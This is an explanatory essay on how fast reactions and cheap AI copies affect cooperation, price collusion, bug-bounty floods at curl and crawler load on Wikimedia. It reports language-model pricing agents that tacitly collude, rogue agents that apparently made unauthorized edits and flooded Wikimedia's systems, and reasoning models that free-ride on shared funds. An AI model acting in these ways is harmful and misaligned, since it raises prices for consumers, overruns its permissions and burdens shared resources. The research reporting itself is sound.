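Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If one cuts its price and the other takes a week to notice, the first gets a week of extra customers. If the other matches the cut within a minute, the first gains almost nothing and both end up selling at the lower price, so neither has much reason to cut.

Speed can therefore support cooperation as well as undermine it. Fast reactions might help two states keep a truce, which would be good for nearly everyone, but at the petrol stations they help the owners at the drivers' expense.

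### How quick retaliation deters defection

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player does better by defecting if the game is played only once. In a repeated game with no fixed end, both players might instead follow a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

The discount factor *d* is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. It is below 1 if players are impatient or if the game might end first. A player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A player who defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when

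3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A round lasts as long as it takes to answer a defection, which is the reaction lag *L*. If players discount the future at a rate *r*, then

d = e^(−rL)

so a shorter lag moves *d* closer to 1. Take two firms whose relationship has about an even chance of ending within a year, which makes *r* about 0.7 per year. If each needs a year to answer the other, *d* is 0.497, just too low for cooperation. It rises to 0.94 if they answer within a month and 0.998 if they answer within a day. As the blog Overcoming Bias points out, it is hard to make people live longer or care more about the future, but often much easier to have them interact more frequently.

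These numbers also suggest that AI may add little where people already react quickly enough. Cutting the reaction time from a month to a millisecond only raises *d* from 0.94 to almost 1, and cooperation required only 0.5. Extra speed matters more when mutual cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection. If mutual defection gave each side 2.9 points instead of 1, *d* would have to be at least 0.95, and reacting after a month would be slightly too slow.

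A high discount factor also makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating, however fast they react. Experiments are needed to find out what players do when both outcomes are possible.

### Cooperation in continuous time

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) anonymously paired students to play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and a player who cooperated while the other defected got 0. The experimenters varied the other two payoffs.

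In the continuous version, the students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each saw the other's choice almost at once. Another version divided the minute into eight steps, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each step. In the one-shot version, they saw them only at the end of the minute. The possible earnings were the same in all three. The table shows the median share of the minute that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once they had practised.

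| Points for exploiting the other | Points each if both defect | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In continuous play, the median player responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the game's length. A defector gained very little in that time and usually went back to cooperating. When someone broke off cooperation with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually resumed it 85% of the time. Most lasting defections came in the final few seconds.

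The students knew when each game would end, which makes the result more surprising. By the standard argument, both players should defect in the last moment. Each should then defect just before that, since cooperation is about to end anyway, and so on back to the beginning. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that fast players have little reason to get their defection in first. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until the end but answers any defection after a lag *L*, measured as a share of the game. Compared with perfectly timed defection, this costs at most

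(x + y − 10) × L

where *x* is the payoff for exploiting the other player and *y* is the payoff when both defect. With *x* = 18, *y* = 4 and a lag of 0.01, the cost is 0.12 points in a game worth about 10, so a player may well not bother to defect early. With eight steps the lag is 0.125, and the cost rises to 1.5 points.

If players ignore losses of this size, and if their planned defections fall evenly over the last part of the game, the model gives a median cooperation rate of

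1 − √2 × x × L/(10 − y)

Friedman and Oprea tested this with new sessions that divided the minute into 2 to 60 steps, using payoffs of 18 and 4. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 steps, 47% with 8 and 93% with 60. The students' behaviour was close to these predictions. Cooperation never became established with 2 or 4 steps, and with 60 one-second steps it approached the level in continuous play.

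This is good evidence that reaction time itself affects cooperation, because the experimenters changed almost nothing else. But the students could see exactly what their partners did, and being exploited for half a second usually cost them less than a cent. Conflicts between states or AI developers often lack both features.

### When the first strike is decisive

Retaliation deters a defector only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose a victim of defection can do so with probability *q*. Otherwise, the defector goes on getting 5 points in every later round. The expected payoff in each later round is then *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5, or 5 − 4*q*, and cooperation holds when

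3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d(5 − 4q)/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

q × d ≥ 0.5

The table applies this to the two firms with *r* = 0.7 per year.

| Chance that the victim can retaliate | Discount factor needed | Longest reaction lag that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 80% | 0.625 | 8 months |
| 60% | 0.83 | 3 months |
| 50% | 1 | Only an instant response |
| 40% | 1.25 | None |

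A faster response can make up for a lower chance of retaliation only while that chance is at least one half, because *d* never exceeds 1. Below one half, the only ways to support cooperation are to make the victim harder to disable or victory less valuable.

This result depends heavily on the value of victory. If an unanswered defector got 3 points in each later round, the same as from cooperation, the condition would become *d*(1 + *q*) ≥ 1. A fast enough response would then support cooperation at any *q* above zero. Speed stops helping only when permanent victory is better than continued cooperation, which is what some people expect from winning a race to build advanced AI.

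Faster attacks can also lower *q*. If a cyberattack takes a week to disable a country's military networks, the country can retaliate on the second day. If it takes ten minutes, the country will respond too late even if its response time has fallen from a day to an hour. Nuclear powers dealt with a similar problem partly by putting missiles on submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find and destroy. This protected their ability to retaliate without requiring them to decide any faster.

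### When the evidence is noisy

Quick retaliation can also go wrong when players are unsure what the other side did. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compared three changes to a long-running partnership: a lower interest rate, which makes future profits matter more; a shorter period before partners could change their actions; and a shorter delay before they received information about the results.

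If the partners can observe each other perfectly, lowering the interest rate, acting more often and getting reports sooner all have the same effect, as the formula *d* = e^(−rL) implies. With imperfect information, a lower interest rate still always makes cooperation easier. But when the interest rate is already low, acting more often or getting reports sooner always makes cooperation harder.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A shop owner can see the shop's takings but not whether her partner works hard. Takings average 100 a day if he works hard and 90 if he slacks, with a standard deviation of 20 because of luck. Suppose she ends the partnership if takings fall below 95. If she judges him on each day's takings, a hard-working partner has a 40% chance of failing on any given day, and she will probably dismiss him within two days. If she judges him on his average over 100 days,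 his chance of failing is 0.6%.

She could make mistakes equally rare on a single day by lowering the limit to 50. But a partner who slacked would then fall below it on only about 2% of days, which would hardly deter slacking.

Waiting 100 days to judge her partner works less well if they can both see the takings every day. After 90 good days, he knows he is safe and can slack for the last ten. After 90 terrible days, he may expect to fail whatever he does, so he has no reason to work. If nobody sees the figures until the end, he has a reason to keep working, because any day might make the difference. A reporting delay can therefore support cooperation even though it slows everyone's response.

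The effect of faster reactions on cooperation depends partly on how easy it is to observe a defection. A price on a website is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a rival laboratory has quietly weakened its safety tests, or which government was behind a cyberattack, and responding within a millisecond leaves no time to find out. AI might also help people gather better evidence, but that benefit would not come from reacting faster and could require a slower response.

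### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Online sellers are close to the ideal case for cooperation through speed, because they can see and quickly match each other's prices, and one price cut rarely puts a rival out of business. Friedman and Oprea describe a case from the early 1990s, when a computer system let US airlines change fares quickly and monitor their rivals. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep fares high, which cost passengers up to $2 billion.

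People ran those airlines and chose their strategy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could learn to do the same without instructions. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. After every action, the program updates one entry:

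new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + d × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and *d* is the discount factor. In the main experiment, each of two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 prices to choose from, each table had 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually relied more on what they had learned. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand.

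Once their behaviour had settled, their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For example, a firm that would earn 100 under competition and 200 under monopoly would typically earn 170 to 190.

Programs can charge high prices without having learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which programs restricted output even more when they had no memory, and so had no way to punish a rival. Those programs may have failed to find their best strategy. In Calvano and colleagues' own study, a price cut led to a period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones, much as a threat of retaliation requires. Without memory, the programs made only modest extra profits. Extra profits also fell to 16% of the possible gain when the discount factor was 0.35. This is roughly what theory predicts, because a grim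 trigger strategy could not support monopoly prices in this market at a discount factor below about 0.4.

The programs learned this very slowly. With typical settings, their behaviour settled after about 850,000 periods, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day and about 19 months at one a minute. Faster trading would therefore make the result much more relevant, though the random prices the programs try while learning would still be expensive. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, and they present the experiment as a demonstration that such collusion is possible.

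### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of models set prices in a similar simulated market. Each model saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales. Each was instructed to maximise long-term profit, but the instructions did not mention retaliation, collusion or that the rival was a computer. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In an updated version of the paper from August 2026, the result also held for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

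Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, the sellers' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their choices. They returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about a price war was at least part of the cause of high prices.

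Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured how well this cooperation survives when sellers differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, as the sellers. They told patient sellers to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted ones to consider only immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
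|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

If the competitive price were $10, two patient models would charge about $12.20. Making one seller short-sighted cut this increase by more than half, as expected if cooperation depends on both sides valuing the future. Giving one seller less data had a larger effect, because a seller that can't see a price cut can't credibly threaten to punish it.

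Three patient sellers raised prices more than two did, even though each had more customers to win by undercutting the others. But the three took longer to reach a stable price, and collusion among five sellers never lasted. Differences in ability did not prevent collusion, as the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

The obvious objection is that experimenters choose the market, the information and the instructions, and that other reasonable choices lead to competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. In its main market, two sellers offer identical goods and the seller with the lower price gets every customer, so the incentive to undercut is as strong as possible.

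They first paired seven ordinary learning algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. In one of the three exceptions, an algorithm called UCB played against itself and kept prices close to the maximum. UCB learns only from its own profits and does not consider how a rival will respond, so this is another case where high prices do not prove that sellers are deterring each other.

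With language models, the result depended on how the seller used them. Models that were given the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that were given only a summary of past results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price. This fits the idea that slower responses weaken cooperation. But the slower models also had less detailed information and chose probabilities for several prices instead of a single price, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to speed.

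The objection is less reassuring because sellers will make these choices with their own profits in mind. Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but a seller who benefits from high prices has little reason to add them. It is also natural for a seller who has never thought about collusion to give a pricing agent frequent updates and full price histories.

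Some evidence comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a field study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing software raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though it doesn't show how. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That finding is harder to interpret, because those firms may have differed in other ways, or the AI may have found customers willing to pay more.

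These studies do not isolate the effect of language models, which sellers have only recently begun to use for pricing. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note, and the programs in these experiments made none. If quick matching of price cuts keeps prices high, a regulator could instead limit each seller to one price change a day, so that whoever cut first would have a day of extra sales. But prices would also fall more slowly when costs dropped.

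Another approach is to limit what sellers know about each other. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. That case was about competitors sharing information. Public prices are harder to restrict, because customers need them to find the cheapest seller, and a rival's pricing agent can read the same website.

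## Cheap copies and the overuse of shared resources

One pricing agent that checks a shop's website every minute puts almost no load on the site. A hundred thousand such agents could slow it for customers, though each agent's owner would be adding only a little traffic. The website is then a shared resource, like the overfished lake. People could always overuse free websites and open submission systems, but doing so took effort. AI agents remove much of that effort, and developers can run a great many of them.

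### Effort as a filter

Many software projects pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report security flaws. Suppose a project pays $500 for a valid report, and somebody has a hunch with a 1% chance of being right. Sending the report is worth $5 on average. If writing it costs $100 in labor, nobody sends it. If an AI system can write it for $1, the sender expects to make $4, and many people will send such reports.

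Each report also takes $50 of a reviewer's time. Reviewers have to read about 100 such reports to find a valid one, so finding one takes about $5,000 of their time.

A report is worth sending only if its chance of being right is above

c / R

where *c* is the sender's cost and *R* is the reward. At $100 of effort, the chance has to be at least 20%, so reviewers never spend more than about $250 per valid report. At $1 the minimum falls to 0.2%, and the weakest reports that people still bother to send cost reviewers $25,000 for each valid one. The harm done by a single bad report is $50 in both cases. It was tolerable because effort kept the number of bad reports down.

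The example assumes that AI makes reports cheaper but not better. If AI also raised a report's chance of being valid from 1% to 20%, reviewers would again spend $250 per valid report, though they might have far more reports to read. Both situations have occurred at the software project curl within two years.

### Bad reports to curl, then good ones

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its developers estimate it has thirty billion installations. The project began paying for reports of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, recalls that the team used to confirm more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, but that share fell below 5% in 2025.

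Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, classed about 20% of that year's security submissions to curl as "AI slop". A typical example described a crash that had never happened in a function that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Only one report in twenty was genuine, so the team worked 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and one false report could take up all of that time.

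Matters got worse in January 2026, when seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month, and the number of reports fell substantially. It had also moved to a different reporting system, which may explain part of the drop.

The reports came back in March, even though no reward was offered, and they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he credits the improvement more to better AI tools than to any change in the reporting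 system.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Below 5% |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day | Not published |
| Week to November 21, 2026 | Eight in the week | None |

The first two rows imply that the project went from about one confirmed vulnerability every six weeks to about one a week. That is good for curl's users but means more work for the team. Reviewers can simply close a false report, but they have to fix a real flaw, work out which versions contain it and publish a warning. Stenberg wrote in slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each issue takes hours to days of work and that better reports take longer. Even at the 2025 rate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, ten reports a day would take 15 to 120 hours of work daily.

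People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that the reported flaws are real and that leaving them unfixed would make users less safe. Good reports are therefore harder to defend against than bad ones, because the project would lose something of value by keeping them out.

Copying also produces duplicate reports. Several people can run the same tool on the same code, and according to Elektroniktidningen, the same flaw is sometimes reported several days in a row. The first report may be very valuable, but later ones add nothing and still take up a reviewer's time.

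### How curl coped

The project's main response was to share the work among more people. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26 the team would handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent reports had been rated below "high" severity. The drawback for curl's users is that attackers can read about a minor flaw slightly earlier, before a fix is available.

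The team also limited each contributor to two unfinished code changes at a time, as Stenberg reported in his newsletter of October 24, 2026. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI.

The curl project invited some of the load. It joined Anthropic's free scanning service because the company had found a serious flaw in curl, and on November 5 it received a single email claiming 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and 3 not to be bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Many of them involved combinations of settings that no real user had tried.

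By November 21, 2026, the flow of reports had slowed, and newcomers were submitting fixes for some of the publicly reported bugs. Over 200 people had contributed code that year, more than in any previous year, many with some help from AI. Stenberg was spending more time checking their work, but he welcomed the larger team. Four weeks is too short a time to tell whether the new policy caused the improvement, because the number of reports has always varied.

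The flood of reports may also be temporary. In a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*, a developer of the program HAProxy argued that projects are clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and should eventually receive fewer reports than before. Developers can also run the same tools before they release new code. Stenberg is less sure, because the tools are still improving and programmers keep adding new flaws.

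Meanwhile, attackers can search for the same flaws. The November 6 edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an automated OpenAI search that produced 948 working attacks on Linux for about $1.2 million. Each would let someone with ordinary access to a computer take full control of it. The search cost about $1,300 per attack, compared with the $20,000 that a well-known hacking contest has paid for one. Maintainers who fall behind on their reports may therefore be leaving flaws unfixed that others can find cheaply.

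Attackers never exploit most software flaws, however. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in one month, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities registered worldwide in 2026, only about 200 had reached the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use. Much of the repair work probably prevents no attack, but developers can't tell in advance which repairs matter.

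### Crawlers on Wikipedia's servers

Websites have the same problem with readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, gives its content away but pays for the servers. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports a large rise in demand since the beginning of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. The bandwidth used to download such files grew by 50% in a little over a year. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes the rise to crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) gathering data to train AI models.

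A crawler also costs more to serve than a person does. Wikimedia keeps popular pages on servers close to its readers, but crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone opens, which have to come from a central data centre. According to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), bots made up about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view creates roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Techdirt describes similar trouble at many open-source software sites, which usually have far less money than Wikipedia.

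In response, Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about a quarter of automated requests by March 2026, up to billions a day, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). Older crawlers, such as those of search engines, identified themselves and slowed down when a server was overloaded. Many new ones pose as ordinary browsers. When websites limit traffic from data centres, crawler operators pay companies to route requests through people's home internet connections. These networks can cover hundreds of millions of addresses, so limiting requests from each address achieves little.

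In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported millions of requests, and hundreds of thousands of database queries, from AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) says the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia service in May. OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not verified a link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. The evidence of heavy traffic is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it caused the outage.

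This case is also troubling because possibly nobody at OpenAI decided to send this traffic. The company acknowledges that its agents behaved unpredictably. A price or a fine might persuade a company to stop crawling Wikipedia for training data, since it chose to do so. If nobody chose to send the traffic, a price would work only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to supervise its agents better.

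### Magazines, preprints and public comments

Editors who accept work from strangers have had similar floods. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which pays its writers, received about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 genuine ones. The machine-written stories were bad, but someone still had to open each one to find that out. The magazine closed to submissions that month and reopened a few weeks later.

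The main preprint server for computer science, where researchers post papers before peer review, changed its rules in October 2025. It had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and its moderators blamed language models for making such papers quick to write. It now takes review articles and opinion papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. The new rule reduces the moderators' work by shifting it to peer reviewers, most of whom are unpaid, and it delays honest authors.

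Public bodies had the problem before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had sent 7.7 million of them using simple software. Officials can group comments that repeat the same wording, but this is harder when a language model words each comment differently.

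### Language models sharing a fishery

In all these cases, the people who sent the traffic or the reports lost little if the resource was harmed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in an easier situation, where the users of a resource depend on it themselves and can talk to each other. Its simulation, GovSim, has three versions: a fishery, a pasture and a river that factories pollute.

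In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If less than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. A run counts as a success if the fish last for 12 months.

The agents can safely take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80. Another month at 12 each leaves 20, which grow back to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. A small excess therefore destroys the fishery quickly unless the agents notice the decline and cut back.

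Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Discussion helped, since agents that could not talk used up the resource faster. Telling each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it planned to also helped. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they did not work out the long-term effect of their choices on the group.

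If that is right, more capable models should do better. A 2025 replication by Curvo and colleagues, which added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, found that large models could sustain the resource without the extra hint, while small ones needed it. In mixed groups, stronger models also led weaker ones to take less. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in a game where models chose how much to pay into a common fund. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often contributed little, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently. Better reasoning helps an agent see both that overfishing will ruin the lake and that it can profit from others' contributions.

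These models are all old by late-2026 standards, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The simulations also leave out Wikimedia's difficulty, because the fishing agents starve if the lake is empty, while a crawler's owner can copy Wikipedia and move on to the next site.

### Copying until wages reach running costs

Some writers expect copying to have much larger effects in the long run, because the copies themselves would compete for work and resources. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Its owner can train it for a job once and then copy it a million times.

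Hanson predicts that people will go on making copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run. A simple example shows where this ends. Suppose the hourly wage for some task is

w = 50 − N/1,000

where *N* is the number of copies doing it, and running a copy costs $2 an hour. With 10,000 copies the wage is $40, so a new copy brings its owner a profit of $38 an hour. People keep adding copies until there are 48,000 of them and the wage is $2. Hanson's own estimate is a little less extreme, with nearly all wages ending up within about four times the cost of hardware and supporting services. He needs only about 1,000 scanned people competing for work to reach this result.

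He doesn't describe this world as miserable. Ems would work most of the time for low pay, but they need not feel hunger, pain or sickness, and most humans would live comfortably on the edges of the em economy. Total output could also be enormous despite low wages, and he thinks it might double every few weeks.

The conclusion depends on anyone being free to make copies. If one company controlled all the copies in the example, it would stop at 24,000, where it would earn the most, and the wage would be $26. Today's leading AI developers keep their best models' weights secret, so each controls how many copies of its own model exist, though competition between developers pushes prices down as free copying does.

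The argument also works differently for resources that have owners. Chips and electricity have a price, so an extra copy has to produce enough value to cover the cost of what it uses. Nobody charges for a volunteer reviewer's attention, so copies can keep using it after the harm exceeds the benefit. Falling wages in Hanson's world would hurt anyone who lives by working, but they are not by themselves a collective-action problem like curl's.

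The number of AI copies can grow faster than almost any increase in resources. Suppose there is enough hardware to run a million copies, and the population starts at 1,000 and doubles every month. It reaches the limit in ten months, and doubling the hardware delays this by only one month. Once the hardware is full, the population can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

A law could also limit the number of copies. Hanson accepts that this would prevent the fall in wages, but he thinks it would need strong global coordination and enough surveillance to catch people who copied in secret.

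### Bostrom's argument about what competition removes

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom argues that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what people value. Humour, love, play and art may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help in an economy of digital minds. If they didn't, minds that spent all their resources on work and copying themselves would gradually outnumber the rest. In his bleakest scenario, minds hand over one function after another to more efficient software until nobody is left to enjoy the results.

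A small difference in growth is enough for this to happen. Suppose 99% of resources belong to minds that spend a tenth of their income on things they enjoy and grow by 9% in each round. The other 1% belong to minds that reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The second group catches up after about 500 rounds. That is five centuries if a round takes a year, which gives a society plenty of time to object, but less than a year and a half if a round takes a day.

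Bostrom presents this only as a possibility. For it to happen, the minds that work all the time would have to keep their advantage for hundreds of rounds, and their copies would have to inherit the same priorities. Enjoyment would also have to be a real disadvantage, though it might instead make minds more creative or easier to trust. And owners who value art could refuse to let anyone take their resources. Their share of the economy would then shrink, but they would not become poorer.

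He proposes a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level that could tax or forbid the most destructive forms of competition. The obvious drawback is that everybody would then depend on that authority being good. It would be a drastic remedy for a problem nobody has yet observed, whereas websites and reviewers need something much more modest now.

### Who pays for the remedies

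The simplest remedies change the sender's incentives. In the opening example, a report cost $1 to write, the reward was $500, and each review cost $50. The table compares three changes.

| Rule | Lowest chance of success worth sending | Most that reviewers spend per valid report | Expected gain for a good reporter (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2% | $25,000 | $249 |
| Reward cut to $100 | 1% | $5,000 | $49 |
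| $50 fee for every report | 10.2% | $490 | $199 |
| $50 deposit, returned if the report is valid | 9.3% | $540 | $224 |

The deposit looks best in theory. It removes nearly all of the hopeless reports, costs a good reporter only $25 on average, and pays for the reviewer's time whenever a report is wrong. Curl considered charging but decided against it. Stenberg objected that international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a charge would keep out some people with genuine findings. A $50 deposit is a serious obstacle for a student in a poor country, though not for a security company. The table is also based on the assumption that people report flaws for money, but curl offered no reward for the reports it received after March 2026.

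Charging for access is suited to companies that use a service heavily and repeatedly. Clubic's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* explains that Wikimedia Enterprise sells large users fast, organised access to Wikimedia's data so that they help to pay for the load they create. Ordinary readers still pay nothing. Several technology companies have made arrangements with Wikimedia, but OpenAI has not, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. A company has little reason to pay while it can take the same pages for free, so charging works only if Wikimedia can block those who don't pay. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) suggests that AI agents could negotiate such payments themselves.

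Rate limits avoid the trouble of handling money, but they only work if one user can't pose as many users. If a site allows each account two submissions a day, someone with 1,000 accounts can send 2,000 a day. Stenberg found bans on bad reporters nearly useless because a banned person could open a new account for free.

Proof of identity closes that gap but reduces privacy. Wikimedia uses a mild version. Anyone can read the site without identifying themselves, but software that makes many requests gets a higher limit the more clearly its operator identifies it. This puts most of the burden on heavy users. Sites that instead require every visitor to prove they are human pass the burden to their readers, and a whistleblower or someone living under a repressive government may have good reasons not to give a name.

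Reviewers can also use cheap AI labour to screen reports. Suppose a screening program costs $1 per report, rejects 90% of bad reports and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If one report in 100 is valid, about 11 of the 100 reach a human reviewer, and the cost per valid report falls from $5,000 to about $700. The wrong rejections harm honest reporters, whose work is discarded, and users, who keep running software with a flaw that somebody had already found.

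Screening is much less useful when most reports are good. Of the 45 claims in Anthropic's email to curl, 41 described real problems, so a perfect filter for false reports would have saved the team very little work. The difficult part was deciding which problems were serious, and Stenberg finds AI systems bad at that. Curl has had more success using AI to check new code before release, which leaves fewer flaws to report.

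Somebody still has to fix the remaining flaws. Stenberg would like the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts so the project could hire more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to do more. In Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), she asks them to at least make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so the owners can decide how to treat them. That would cost an AI company little compared with what Wikimedia spent working out whose agents had been using its servers.

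## Whether copies of one model act as one party

In the earlier example of a shared lake, ten boat owners overfish because each bears only a tenth of the loss. If one person owned all ten boats, she would bear the whole loss and would not overfish. A thousand copies of one AI model might behave like the ten owners or like the single owner.

Acting as one party removes only the conflicts among the copies. If a lake belongs to somebody else, a fleet with one owner has no more reason to avoid overfishing it than ten separate boats do. The fleet may even deplete the lake faster, because its crews don't get in each other's way.

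### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour copies that act as one. He was writing about brain emulations, the "ems" of Hanson's book, not language models. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

People do their best work when they are rested and interested, which is only a small part of the week. An owner could save an em in that state, start a fresh copy for every short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The owner could also teach a million copies in different ways and use the best one as the template for the next round. Both methods involve deleting enormous numbers of copies, so they work much better with ems that accept deletion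 than with ems that would rather escape.

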